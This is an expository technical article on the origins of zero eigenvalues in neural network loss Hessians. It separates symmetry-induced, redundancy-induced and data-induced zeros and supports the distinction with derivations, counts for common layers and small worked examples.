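# Separating symmetry-induced and data-induced zero eigenvalues of the loss Hessian

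## The loss Hessian and why many of its eigenvalues are zero

The loss Hessian of a neural network is the matrix of second derivatives of its training loss with respect to its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It describes how the loss curves around a given parameter setting. Researchers use it to design optimizers, prune networks, estimate how certain a prediction is, and compare how "flat" different solutions are. In trained networks, most of its eigenvalues are zero or very close to it. A zero eigenvalue can result from a continuous symmetry of the parameters, from two hidden units that duplicate or cancel each other, or from a training set too small or too narrow to determine the parameters.

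### The Hessian and its kernel

Write the network as a function $f(\theta, x)$, where $\theta$ is a list of $p$ parameters, $x$ is an input, and the result is a list of $C$ outputs. A training set consists of $n$ inputs $x_i$ with targets $y_i$, and the training loss is the average error over it:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(\theta, x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Two standard choices of $\ell$ are squared loss, $\tfrac12\|f-y\|^2$, and cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Cross-entropy is the usual choice for classifiers.

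The gradient $\nabla L$ is the vector of the loss's $p$ first derivatives, and a critical point is a parameter setting where they are all zero. The Hessian $H$ is the $p \times p$ matrix with entries $\partial^2 L/\partial\theta_j\partial\theta_k$. Near a critical point, a small change $\delta$ in the parameters changes the loss by about $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$. Since $H$ is symmetric, it has $p$ real eigenvalues with mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. The kernel of $H$ is the set of vectors $v$ with $Hv=0$, and its nonzero vectors are called null directions. The number of zero eigenvalues is the dimension of the kernel.

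The loss has zero curvature along a null direction of the Hessian, but it need not be constant. For example, $L=\theta^4$ has second derivative zero at the origin but rises on both sides. Conversely, a direction of constant loss need not be a null direction. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) gives the example $\xi^2-\zeta^2$, which is constant along the diagonal $\xi=\zeta$ although its Hessian has eigenvalues $2$ and $-2$. This cannot happen at a minimum, where no eigenvalue is negative.

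Arjevani also points out that zero eigenvalues deserve separate treatment from small nonzero ones, because measuring a parameter in different units changes the nonzero eigenvalues but not the dimension of the kernel.

### The bulk and the outliers

Around 2016, convergence proofs for gradient descent commonly assumed a Hessian with no zero eigenvalues. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) computed the full Hessian for small networks. They trained networks of ReLU units, which output $\max(0,z)$ for input $z$, on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. After training, the eigenvalues clustered at zero, and widening the hidden layer increased the number there.

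Their simpler experiment used points in the plane drawn from two Gaussians, centred at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and five networks with between 18 and 434 parameters. Two eigenvalues stood apart from the rest. Adding parameters enlarged the bulk of eigenvalues at zero, and the pattern was the same with squared loss instead of cross-entropy. They linked the bulk to the architecture and the outliers to the data.

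In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) then varied the number of classes by drawing inputs from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 30 units on each dataset. In the runs they plotted, the number of eigenvalues above the visible gap equaled the number of clusters.

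The results in their appendix are less consistent. For a ReLU network trained by gradient descent on 20 clusters, a rule that cuts the spectrum at its largest gap finds 4 outliers, while a rule that cuts at the largest ratio of neighbouring eigenvalues finds 21. For a network with tanh units (a smooth S-shaped activation) and 5 clusters, the same two rules find 2 and 17. The summary "about as many outliers as classes" therefore fits the ReLU runs fairly well but is doubtful for tanh. It also doesn't carry over to regression, where Arjevani finds that the number of outliers grows with the input dimension even though the network has a single output.

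*The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) raised another doubt about the early measurements, which used networks with only thousands of parameters when practical ones had tens of millions or more. Later measurements, which Arjevani reviews, showed similar spectra across a wide range of architectures and datasets.

These experiments measured near-zero eigenvalues, not exact zeros. In the 2016 two-blob runs, training stopped with a gradient norm of about $10^{-4}$, so the end point was not strictly a critical point, and a few small negative eigenvalues remained. Any count of "zeros" therefore depends on a cutoff. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) treats a direction as flat when its eigenvalue is below a set fraction of the largest one. That fraction ranges from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$, depending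 on the experiment.

### Splitting the Hessian in two

The loss depends on the parameters only through the outputs, and this gives the Hessian a useful structure. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j} = \frac1n\sum_{i}\sum_{a=1}^{C} \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial f_a}\,\frac{\partial f_a(x_i)}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

Differentiate once more, with respect to $\theta_k$. The product rule gives two terms. In one, the new derivative falls on $\partial\ell_i/\partial f_a$ and brings out a second derivative of $\ell$ times another first derivative of the outputs. In the other it falls on $\partial f_a/\partial\theta_j$ and produces a second derivative of the network itself. Hence

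$$H \;=\; \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i J_i^\top A_i J_i}_{G} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i\sum_a \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial f_a}\,\nabla_\theta^2 f_a(x_i)}_{R}.$$

Here $J_i$ is the $C\times p$ matrix of first derivatives of the outputs at input $x_i$, and $A_i$ is the $C \times C$ matrix of second derivatives of $\ell$ with respect to the outputs. $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix and $R$ is the residual term. According to *Error whitening* (2026), $G$ comes from nonlinear least squares and is usually motivated as a Hessian approximation with no negative eigenvalues.

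Stacking the blocks $J_i$ for a given set of inputs gives the output Jacobian $J$, which has $nC$ rows and $p$ columns. The vector $Jv$ is the first-order change in all outputs on those inputs when the parameters move along $v$. Under squared loss, each $A_i$ is the identity, so $v^\top G v = \|Jv\|^2/n$. Therefore $G$ and $J$ have the same kernel, which consists of the directions that change no output on the data to first order. Under cross-entropy, the kernel of $G$ can be larger than that of $J$, because adding the same number to every class score does not change the probabilities. A direction whose only effect on each training example is such a shift is in the kernel of $G$ but not in that of $J$.

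The residual term vanishes in two important situations.

The residual term vanishes under squared loss when the network interpolates, meaning that it fits every training target exactly, because the error $\partial\ell_i/\partial f_a = f_a-y_a$ is then zero for every example. A zero gradient is not enough, because the gradient is an average over examples, and the contributions of nonzero errors can cancel. Under cross-entropy, if a two-class network gives the correct class a large score margin $s$, the first derivative of $\ell$ with respect to $s$ is about $-e^{-s}$ and the second is about $e^{-s}$. Both parts of the Hessian shrink together, so a confident classifier need not have a residual term that is small relative to $G$.

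The other situation is a well-specified model in the population limit, where an expectation over the data distribution replaces the average over $n$ examples. Arjevani defines a model as well specified at a parameter setting if, for almost every input, the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs averages to zero over that input's targets. With squared loss, this means that the network outputs the input's mean target. The derivative is still noisy on single examples, but the noise multiplies a matrix $\nabla^2_\theta f_a(x)$ that depends on the input and not the target, so it averages out. A finite sample leaves a remainder that shrinks as the sample grows.

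Outside these situations, dropping $R$ is a judgement call. Sagun and colleagues argued in 2017 that $R$ is negligible late in training if the errors are uncorrelated with the network's second derivatives. They found that the negative eigenvalues, which only $R$ can produce, were orders of magnitude smaller than the outliers. That is reasonable evidence for their networks, though Arjevani finds a non-negligible $R$ at local minima that are not global. Huang and colleagues instead make $R$ vanish by changing the loss, replacing the targets with the trained network's own outputs. The network then fits its targets perfectly, so the Hessian of the new loss is exactly $G$.

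For someone hunting the origin of zeros, the kernel of $G$ is the easier object, and a single ReLU unit with two weights is enough to see why. Let $f(x)=a\max(0,wx)$ with $a=w=1$, and take one example with $x=1$ and squared loss. If the target is $1$, the fit is exact and

$$H = G = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $2$ and $0$. If the target is $0$, then $G$ stays the same but $R$ contributes $1$ to each off-diagonal entry, and the eigenvalues of $H$ become $3$ and $-1$. The zero is gone, although the network is the same function as before. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, state the general rule: a symmetry of the network's function gives $G$ a zero at every parameter setting, whereas it guarantees one for $H$ only at critical points.

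ReLU networks give another, more technical reason. Their outputs have kinks, and Arjevani shows that averaging second derivatives over samples can miss the curvature the kinks create. For $\max(0, X-w)$ with Gaussian $X$, the second derivative in $w$ is zero on almost every sample, but the second derivative of the expected value is the Gaussian density at $w$. $G$ avoids this problem because it contains only first derivatives of the network.

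### Three zeros that look alike

Sagun and colleagues used this split in 2017 to explain the bulk, arguing that $G$ cannot have full rank when there are more parameters than training examples. Arjevani objects that the bulk persists when examples far outnumber parameters, and also in the expected loss, which involves no finite sample, so too little data can be only one of the causes. Three tiny models, each with squared loss and an exact fit so that $H=G$, illustrate the causes that have to be separated.

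- A rescalable ReLU unit, $f(x)=a\max(0,wx)$ at $a=w=1$, with the example $x=1$, $y=1$. Multiplying $w$ by a positive number and dividing $a$ by it changes nothing, so raising $w$ and lowering $a$ equally is a null direction.
- A unit with a duplicate, $f(x)=a_1\tanh(w_1x)+a_2\tanh(w_2x)$ at $w_1=w_2$. Raising $a_1$ and lowering $a_2$ equally is a null direction.
- A two-weight linear model, $f(x)=\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ at $\theta=(1,1)$, fitted to the single example $x=(1,1)$, $y=2$. Raising $\theta_1$ and lowering $\theta_2$ equally is a null direction.

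The ReLU unit and the linear model have the same Hessian, the matrix of four ones above. In the duplicated network, the Hessian block for $a_1$ and $a_2$ is a multiple of that matrix. We therefore can't use the eigenvalues or eigenvectors to determine what causes the zero eigenvalue.

Adding data can remove a data-induced zero but not a symmetry-induced one. If the linear model gets a second example, $x=(1,0)$ with $y=1$, its eigenvalues become about $1.31$ and $0.19$. The zero disappears because moving along the old null direction changes the output on the new input. It doesn't change the output on $x=(2,2)$, so that example would have left the zero in place. If the ReLU unit gets a second example, $x=2$ with $y=2$, its eigenvalues become $5$ and $0$. No further example can remove that zero, since the rescaling preserves the output on every input. The same is true of the zero that comes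 from the trade between $a_1$ and $a_2$.

The null direction from trading $a_1$ against $a_2$ has a different origin from the one produced by the ReLU rescaling. The rescaling can be applied at every parameter setting and is a parameter symmetry, meaning a transformation, defined without reference to the data, that leaves the function unchanged. Applying it in all possible ways traces a curve of equivalent settings, called the orbit, and the null direction is tangent to that curve. The trade between $a_1$ and $a_2$ leaves the function unchanged only where the two tanh units coincide. Swapping the units is a symmetry at every setting, but it is a discrete change, so it has no tangent direction.

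A symmetry-induced zero has a direction tangent to the orbit of a continuous parameter symmetry. A redundancy-induced zero has a direction that changes no output to first order on any input but is not tangent to such an orbit. A data-induced zero has a direction that would change the output on some input missing from the data. One network can have several kinds at once. With a single example at $x=1$ and $a_1=a_2=\tfrac12$, $w_1=w_2=1$, three of the duplicated tanh network's four eigenvalues are zero. Adding a second example at $x=2$ makes one of these nonzero, and the other two stay zero however much data is added.

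In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) also distinguish redundancies that hold for all inputs from those that hold on a specific dataset, and note that the latter can be much more numerous.

Whether a zero eigenvalue comes from a symmetry or from the data affects how to interpret several common quantities. In *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021) interpret the rank of the Hessian, $p$ minus the number of zeros, as the effective number of parameters. By this measure, the ReLU unit and the linear model on one example each have one effective parameter. This is correct for the ReLU unit on any data, because near this setting its two weights affect the output only through their product. The linear model has two adjustable slopes, and its count is 1 only because the dataset has a single example.

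Determinants are even more sensitive to zero eigenvalues, because a single one makes the determinant zero, and Bayesian formulas that divide by its square root break down. The usual fix is to multiply only the nonzero eigenvalues. This treats both kinds of zero alike, although only the data-induced ones represent real uncertainty about new inputs. Flatness comparisons also fail to distinguish the two kinds. Two networks can be equally flat along a direction even if moving along it leaves one network's function unchanged but changes the other's predictions on every input outside the training set.

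## Zero eigenvalues forced by continuous symmetries

A continuous symmetry of the loss gives the Hessian a zero eigenvalue at any critical point where the symmetry moves the parameters, and further data cannot remove this eigenvalue. For example, the ReLU unit $f(x)=a\max(0,wx)$ is unchanged when $w$ is multiplied and $a$ is divided by the same positive number. Differentiating the invariance of the loss twice proves the result and also gives the curvature along the symmetry at non-critical points.

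### The orbit-tangent identity

Let $\phi(\alpha,\theta)$ be a smooth family of parameter transformations, with $\phi(0,\theta)=\theta$, such that

$$L(\phi(\alpha,\theta)) = L(\theta)\quad\text{for all }\alpha\text{ and }\theta.$$

The derivative of $\phi$ with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha=0$, written $\phi'(\theta)$, is the velocity with which $\theta$ starts to move, so it is tangent to the orbit. For the ReLU unit, the family that multiplies $w$ by $e^{\alpha}$ and $a$ by $e^{-\alpha}$ has $\phi'(\theta)=(-a,w)$, with the parameters in the order $(a,w)$.

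The loss does not change with $\alpha$, so its derivative at $\alpha=0$ vanishes:

$$\sum_j \phi'_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_j}=0.$$

The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the orbit. Because this equation holds at every $\theta$, it can be differentiated again, this time with respect to $\theta_k$. The product rule gives

$$H\phi' + (\partial\phi')^\top\nabla L = 0,$$

where $\partial\phi'$ is the matrix with entries $\partial\phi'_j/\partial\theta_k$. At a critical point the second term vanishes and $H\phi'=0$, so $\phi'$ is a null direction of the Hessian unless it is itself zero.

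*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derived this identity for differentiable symmetries in general, whereas earlier papers had treated one architecture at a time. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (Yang and Ziyin, 2025) showed that the transformations need not form a group. Its derivation needs only smoothness and an invertible derivative with respect to $\theta$ near the point in question.

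Many symmetries preserve the network's output on every input as well as the loss. For these symmetries, differentiating $f(\phi(\alpha,\theta),x)=f(\theta,x)$ with respect to $\alpha$ gives $J\phi'=0$ for any set of inputs. Every term of the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ has a block of $J$ as its rightmost factor, so $G\phi'=0$ at every parameter setting and for every dataset. Any curvature of the loss along $\phi'$ must therefore come from the residual term $R$.

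For example, at $a=w=1$ and $x=1$, the ReLU unit with target $0$ has gradient $(1,1)$ and tangent vector $\phi'=(-1,1)$, and $\partial\phi'$ is diagonal with entries $-1$ and $1$. The identity gives $H\phi'=(1,-1)=-\phi'$, so $\phi'$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $-1$. This eigenvalue replaced the zero when the target changed from $1$ to $0$.

Training usually stops near a critical point rather than exactly at one, but the identity also bounds the resulting error. For rescaling, multiplying the gradient by $(\partial\phi')^\top$ only changes the sign of some entries and sets others to zero, so $\|H\phi'\|\le\|\nabla L\|$. For any nonzero $v$, a symmetric matrix $H$ has an eigenvalue within $\|Hv\|/\|v\|$ of zero. If the gradient norm is $10^{-4}$, as in the two-Gaussian runs of 2016, and the tangent vector $\phi'$ has length 1, then $H$ has an eigenvalue of absolute value at most $10^{-4}$.

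### Curvature along an orbit

Kühn and Rosenow illustrate the role of the gradient with a loss of two parameters,

$$L(x,y)=(x^2+y^2-1)^2.$$

Rotating $(x,y)$ about the origin leaves $L$ unchanged, and the tangent vector is $\phi'=(-y,x)$. The Hessian is

$$H = 8\begin{pmatrix}x^2&xy\\xy&y^2\end{pmatrix}+4(x^2+y^2-1)\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

At the minimum $(1,0)$, the Hessian has eigenvalues $8$ and $0$, with the $0$ in the direction of rotation. At $(2,0)$, the eigenvalues are $44$ and $12$, with the $12$ in the direction of rotation. At $(\tfrac12,0)$, the curvature in that direction is $-3$.

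The curvature appears because the Hessian measures the loss along a straight line, while the orbit is a circle. A step of length $\epsilon$ from $(x,0)$ in the $y$ direction ends about $\epsilon^2/(2x)$ farther from the origin. Where the loss has a slope in the radial direction, this changes the loss by an amount proportional to $\epsilon^2$, so the second derivative is nonzero. At the minimum the slope is zero, and the step raises the loss by only an amount proportional to $\epsilon^4$.

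If we treat $x^2+y^2$ as a network's output and $1$ as its target, the two terms of $H$ are its Gauss–Newton and residual parts. The rotation direction is in the kernel of the first term at every point, so all the curvature in that direction comes from the second.

At the origin the gradient is zero, but both Hessian eigenvalues are $-4$. Rotation does not move the origin, so $\phi'=0$ there and the identity holds trivially, without forcing a zero eigenvalue.

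### Counting the zeros

The origin is the simplest case of a general count. If a group of continuous symmetries has several dimensions, some combinations of them may leave a given $\theta$ where it is. These form a subgroup, the stabilizer of $\theta$. As Arjevani states for smooth group actions,

$$\dim(\text{orbit}) = \dim(\text{group})-\dim(\text{stabilizer}),$$

and at a critical point the Hessian has at least this many zero eigenvalues. For the rotations above, the count is $1-0=1$ on the circle of minima and $1-1=0$ at the origin.

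A two-layer linear network $f(x)=W_2W_1x$, with $d$ inputs, $h$ hidden units and $C$ outputs, has a less obvious symmetry. For any invertible $h\times h$ matrix $g$, replacing $W_1$ by $gW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2g^{-1}$ leaves the product unchanged. These matrices form a group of dimension $h^2$. Setting $g=e^{\alpha A}$ and differentiating at $\alpha=0$ gives the tangent vector $(AW_1,\,-W_2A)$, which is zero exactly when $AW_1=0$ and $W_2A=0$.

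If both weight matrices have full rank and $h$ is no larger than the bigger of $d$ and $C$, only $A=0$ satisfies both equations, and the orbit has $h^2$ dimensions. If $h$ exceeds both $d$ and $C$, the solutions form a space of dimension $(h-d)(h-C)$. For example, with $d=2$, $h=3$ and $C=1$, the group has 9 dimensions, the stabilizer 2 and the orbit 7. The network has 9 parameters, so at most two eigenvalues can be nonzero. This matches the number of entries in $W_2W_1$, the matrix that determines the network's output.

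The Hessian has the same number of zero eigenvalues at every point of an orbit of critical points. If a symmetry transformation maps $\theta$ to $\phi$ and has derivative $P$ at $\theta$, then $H(\theta)=P^\top H(\phi)P$. Since $P$ is invertible, the two Hessians have the same rank. Their nonzero eigenvalues can still differ greatly, even though both parameter settings compute the same function.

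### Symmetries of common network components

*Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2022) gives one rule that covers most symmetries between adjacent layers. Consider $f(x)=W_2\sigma(W_1x)$ with activation function $\sigma$. If an invertible matrix $g$ has a matching invertible matrix $\pi(g)$ such that $\sigma(gz)=\pi(g)\sigma(z)$ for every $z$, then replacing $W_1$ with $gW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2\pi(g)^{-1}$ leaves $f$ unchanged. When $\sigma$ is the identity function, every invertible matrix works. For ReLU, the continuous family consists of the diagonal matrices with positive entries, and for the usual sigmoid it contains only the identity matrix.

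The table adds symmetries from output, normalization and attention layers. The counts are for full-rank weights and attention heads with no redundant width. The last column shows whether the symmetry guarantees zero eigenvalues of $H$ away from critical points.

| Component | Transformation | Zeros | Guaranteed everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two linear layers of widths $d,h,C$ | $W_1\to gW_1$, $W_2\to W_2g^{-1}$ | $h^2$ if $h\le\max(d,C)$, otherwise $h(d+C)-dC$ | No |
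| Layer of $h$ ReLU units | Incoming weights and bias times $c>0$, outgoing weights divided by $c$ | $h$ | No |
| Softmax output with $h$ inputs and biases | One vector added to every class's weights, one number to every class's bias | $h+1$ | Yes |
| Normalized unit | Incoming weights times $c>0$ | 1 | No |
| Query–key product of width $d_k$ | $W_Q\to W_Qg^{-1}$, $W_K\to W_Kg^\top$ | $d_k^2$ per head | No |
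| Value–output product of width $d_v$ | $W_V\to W_Vg^{-1}$, $W_O\to gW_O$ | $d_v^2$ per head | No |

Replacing a linear activation with ReLU removes most of the exact symmetries. Kühn and Rosenow use a network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, which has 460 weights. With linear units and Gaussian inputs, its Hessian at an exact fit has $20^2=400$ zero eigenvalues, and the other 60 eigenvalues correspond to the 60 entries of the product matrix. With ReLU units, only the 20 rescaling symmetries remain exact. Of the other 380 zero eigenvalues, 377 become small but nonzero and 3 become large.

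A linear network can have function-preserving directions beyond those given by the invertible matrices. Kühn and Rosenow find $(d-h)(h-C)$ of them when $C<h<d$. They come from adding to $W_1$ a matrix whose columns $W_2$ maps to zero. This transformation is also continuous and requires no knowledge of the data, so the resulting zeros are symmetry-induced too. First-layer biases add another $h$ zeros, because subtracting $W_2u$ from the second bias cancels a shift $u$ in the first.

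The ReLU entry in the table differs from the theorem in Zhao and colleagues, which gives $\max(d,C)$ when the hidden layer is wider than both neighbouring layers. The count should be $h$ at any width. Each unit's tangent vector has nonzero entries only in that unit's own incoming and outgoing weights, so vectors from different units are linearly independent. For example, a network with one input, two hidden ReLU units and one output has two independent rescalings, but $\max(d,C)=1$.

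Softmax turns class scores, or logits, into probabilities, and adding the same constant to every logit leaves those probabilities unchanged. The tangent vector $\phi'$ of this shift is the same at every $\theta$, so $\partial\phi'=0$ and the identity reduces to $H\phi'=0$ everywhere. Kunin and colleagues classify this as a translation symmetry. The shift changes the logits, so $\phi'$ is not in the kernel of $J$, but it still counts as a parameter symmetry because it leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged for any dataset.

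Batch normalization subtracts a unit's mean over a batch of inputs and divides by its standard deviation. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights $w$ by a positive number therefore does not change the loss, and the tangent vector of this symmetry is $w$. Kunin and colleagues obtain $Hw=-\nabla_w L$, where $w$ and $\nabla_wL$ have zeros in all other coordinates. The gradient is perpendicular to $w$, so the curvature along $w$, $w^\top Hw$, is zero at every parameter setting, but $w$ is a null direction only where $\nabla_wL=0$. Anywhere else, $H$ must have a negative eigenvalue, since a Hessian without one would map every direction of zero curvature to zero. A bias placed just before the normalization gives a zero eigenvalue at every parameter setting, because subtracting the mean removes the bias.

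An attention head in a transformer compares positions in a sequence through the product $W_QW_K^\top$ of its query and key matrices, then passes information between them through the product of its value and output matrices. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the resulting symmetries, which have the same form as those of two linear layers. In a transformer of width 512 with eight heads of width 64, these symmetries give $2\cdot8\cdot64^2=65{,}536$ directions per attention layer, one sixteenth of its weights. Many language models also rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position. For the query–key product, the matrix $g$ must then commute with these rotations, and if all the rotation speeds differ, the count falls from $d_k^2$ to $d_k$ per head.

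### Transformations that force no zeros

Swapping two hidden units and all their weights is a discrete symmetry with no tangent vector, so it does not force a zero eigenvalue. For example, the loss $u^2+v^2$ is unchanged when we swap $u$ and $v$, but its Hessian has no zero eigenvalue.

Discrete symmetries constrain the Hessian at the points they leave fixed. Yang and Ziyin show that $P^\top HP=H$ when two units have identical weights and $P$ is the matrix that exchanges them. The Hessian then has no cross terms between changes that affect both units equally and changes that affect them oppositely. The symmetry does not restrict the curvature within either group.

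A continuous transformation that changes the output in a predictable way does not force a zero eigenvalue either. Yang and Ziyin analyze the case where multiplying all weights by $\lambda$ multiplies the output by $\lambda^m$, as in a ReLU network with $m$ layers and no biases. For a single example with output $y$, squared loss and an exact fit, their formula gives $\theta^\top H\theta=m^2y^2$. In the ReLU unit with $a=w=1$ and $y=1$, this is $4$, and dividing by $\|\theta\|^2=2$ gives the eigenvalue $2$. The other eigenvalue, $0$, comes from multiplying one weight and dividing the other by the same factor, which leaves the output unchanged.

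According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, permutations and sign flips form a complete list of symmetries for tanh networks under known conditions, meaning that two such networks computing the same function can differ only in these ways. Both symmetries are discrete, so the hidden layers of such a network contribute no symmetry-induced zeros.

In a two-layer ReLU network, the only symmetries are permutation and rescaling unless two units switch on along the same boundary. Deeper ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries as well, which experiments covered in the survey found more often as depth increased and less often as width increased. The rescaling count is therefore a lower bound on the number of function-preserving directions in a deep ReLU network.

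### Counts for a three-layer ReLU network

Arjevani applies the orbit count to a network with three weight layers and two hidden layers of $h$ ReLU units each. Rescaling contributes $2h$ zero eigenvalues to the Gauss–Newton matrix at almost every parameter setting, for any data and either standard loss. It contributes the same number to the Hessian at critical points. With two classes and cross-entropy, the logit shifts add $h+1$ more, for a total of $3h+1$.

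The $h+1$ zeros from logit shifts occur wherever the Hessian exists, not only at critical points. Arjevani proves this for any network whose last layer is fully connected with two outputs, and shows that there are $h$ such zeros without a final bias. The proof uses group representation theory, but the result also follows directly from the tangent vector being constant, and this argument works for any number of classes.

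The stabilizer can make a large difference to this count. Two-class cross-entropy depends on the final layer only through the difference between its two rows of weights, so one can replace their average with many different functions of the other parameters without changing the loss. For two inputs and $h=2$, the network has 18 parameters, while Arjevani's group of such transformations, together with the rescalings, has 61 dimensions. Most of these transformations move a given parameter setting in the same few directions or not at all, so its orbit has only $3h+1=7$ dimensions.

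Arjevani also examines a family of global minima for this small network, trained on the two-Gaussian problem. At these minima, the Hessian of the expected loss has 12 zero eigenvalues. The symmetries account for 7, and the other 5 correspond to directions outside the orbit.

In larger networks the symmetries usually account for much less. For Gaussian clusters, Sagun and colleagues (2017) used a network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 30 units and two classes. With biases it has 4,022 parameters, and the symmetry count $3h+1$ is 91, or about 2.3 percent of that. The number of weights between the hidden layers grows as $h^2$, while the symmetry count grows as $h$. Exact symmetries therefore can't explain a bulk that contains most of the spectrum. Arjevani likewise finds that, in most of the settings studied, orbit directions make up a vanishing fraction of the kernel.

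### Symmetries that depend on the data

All the transformations so far come from the architecture and the loss function alone. If they could also depend on the training data, data-induced zeros would count as symmetry-induced too. Consider the linear model $f(x)=\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ trained on the single example $x=(1,1)$. Adding $\alpha$ to $\theta_1$ and subtracting it from $\theta_2$ preserves the training loss at every $\theta$. These translations form a continuous group, and the null direction $(1,-1)$ is tangent to its orbits.

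The same construction works for nonlinear networks. Fix a dataset, and suppose that the output Jacobian $J(\theta)$ has constant rank near a setting $\theta_0$. Choose any $v$ in the kernel of $J(\theta_0)$, let $\Pi(\theta)$ be the projection onto the kernel of $J(\theta)$, and move the parameters according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\alpha}=\Pi(\theta)\,v.$$

The velocity is always in the kernel of $J$, so the outputs on the dataset stay constant along the path, which leaves $\theta_0$ in the direction $v$. Any null direction of $J$ is therefore tangent to the orbit of some flow, even a null direction that exists only because the dataset has a single example.

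The definition of a symmetry-induced zero avoids this by requiring the transformation to be chosen before the data. The translation of the linear model doesn't meet this requirement, because adding an example at $x=(1,0)$ makes the loss vary along the translation. The ReLU rescaling does, since its formula contains no $x$. Kunin and colleagues impose the same condition when they study symmetries "present for any dataset".

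The transformation must also be smooth. In the duplicated tanh network, trading outgoing weight between the units does not give a symmetry-induced zero, because a transformation that makes this trade where the units coincide and does nothing elsewhere is discontinuous.

Zhao and colleagues chose a wider definition of symmetry in their 2022 paper to include transformations for activations, such as the sigmoid, that have no continuous symmetry of the usual kind. For a network $W_2\sigma(W_1x)$ and one chosen input $x$, they replace $W_1$ by $gW_1$ for any invertible $g$, which changes the hidden activations from $z=\sigma(W_1x)$ to $\tilde z=\sigma(gW_1x)$. They then replace $W_2$ by $W_2R_zR_{\tilde z}^{-1}$, where $R_z$ is a rotation and scaling that maps the first coordinate vector to $z$. The product $R_zR_{\tilde z}^{-1}$ maps $\tilde z$ back to $z$, so the output at $x$ stays the same.

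A single tanh unit, $f(x)=a\tanh(wx)$, illustrates the construction. Suppose $a=w=1$. If we double $w$, we can keep the output at $x=1$ fixed at $0.762$ by multiplying $a$ by $\tanh(1)/\tanh(2)\approx0.790$. The output at $x=2$ then falls from $0.964$ to $0.789$.

Zhao and colleagues use this difference on other inputs to build ensembles. Networks related by an exact symmetry make identical predictions, so averaging those predictions gains nothing, but the data-dependent transformations produce networks that agree on one input and differ on others. In preliminary experiments, these ensembles were more robust to some adversarial attacks, which alter inputs to cause errors.

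The wider definition is much less useful for explaining zeros, because a symmetry that meets it can disappear when the dataset grows, just as a data-induced zero can. With $k$ training inputs, the new $W_2$ must reproduce the old outputs on all of them. This is generally possible when $k$ is at most the number of hidden units, and generally impossible when $k$ is larger.

The 2025 survey also defines distribution symmetries, which preserve an average over the data distribution but not necessarily the output on any input. These can produce a zero that does not fit any of the three definitions. Let $f(x)=(w\cdot x)^2$, where $w$ and $x$ have two coordinates, and fit it to the target $\|x\|^2$ with inputs from a standard Gaussian. The expected squared loss is

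$$L(w)=\tfrac12\big(3\|w\|^4-8\|w\|^2+8\big),$$

which depends only on the length of $w$. At the minimum, $\|w\|^2=\tfrac43$, and rotating $w$ is a null direction of $H$. Yet the rotation changes the output on almost every input, and the Gaussian leaves no region of inputs uncovered.

The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ gives the direction of rotation a curvature of $\tfrac{16}{3}$, and the residual term $R$ contributes $-\tfrac{16}{3}$, so the Hessian has zero curvature in that direction. Stretching the input distribution along one axis would generally destroy this cancellation. The zero never appears in $G$, and it can't occur when the network fits its targets exactly, because $R$ is then zero.

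## Zero eigenvalues caused by too little or too narrow data

A data-induced zero eigenvalue disappears once the dataset includes an input for which moving the parameters along the corresponding eigenvector changes the model's output. The usual counting argument compares the number of parameters with the number of training outputs. This comparison gives a minimum number of zero eigenvalues, but it can't be used to determine how many of them the data caused.

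### The rank bound

Stack the blocks $J_i$ into the output Jacobian $J$, and place the matrices $A_i$ along the diagonal of one large matrix $A$. The Gauss–Newton matrix is then

$$G=\frac1n\,J^\top A\,J.$$

The rank of a product is at most the rank of any factor. Since $J$ has $nC$ rows, $G$ has rank at most $nC$, and at least $p-nC$ of its $p$ eigenvalues are zero. The bound is slightly stronger for cross-entropy, where $A_i=\mathrm{diag}(q)-qq^\top$ and $q$ is the vector of predicted probabilities for example $i$. This matrix sends the vector of ones to zero and has rank $C-1$, so at least $p-n(C-1)$ eigenvalues of $G$ are zero.

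In a 2017 experiment, Sagun and colleagues trained four networks, with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden units, on 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes. If the networks have one hidden layer, 784 input pixels and biases, the largest has 55,660 parameters. With cross-entropy loss, the rank of $G$ is at most $1{,}000\cdot 9=9{,}000$, so at least 46,660 of its eigenvalues are zero. The smallest network has only 7,960 parameters, so the bound does not imply that any eigenvalues are zero.

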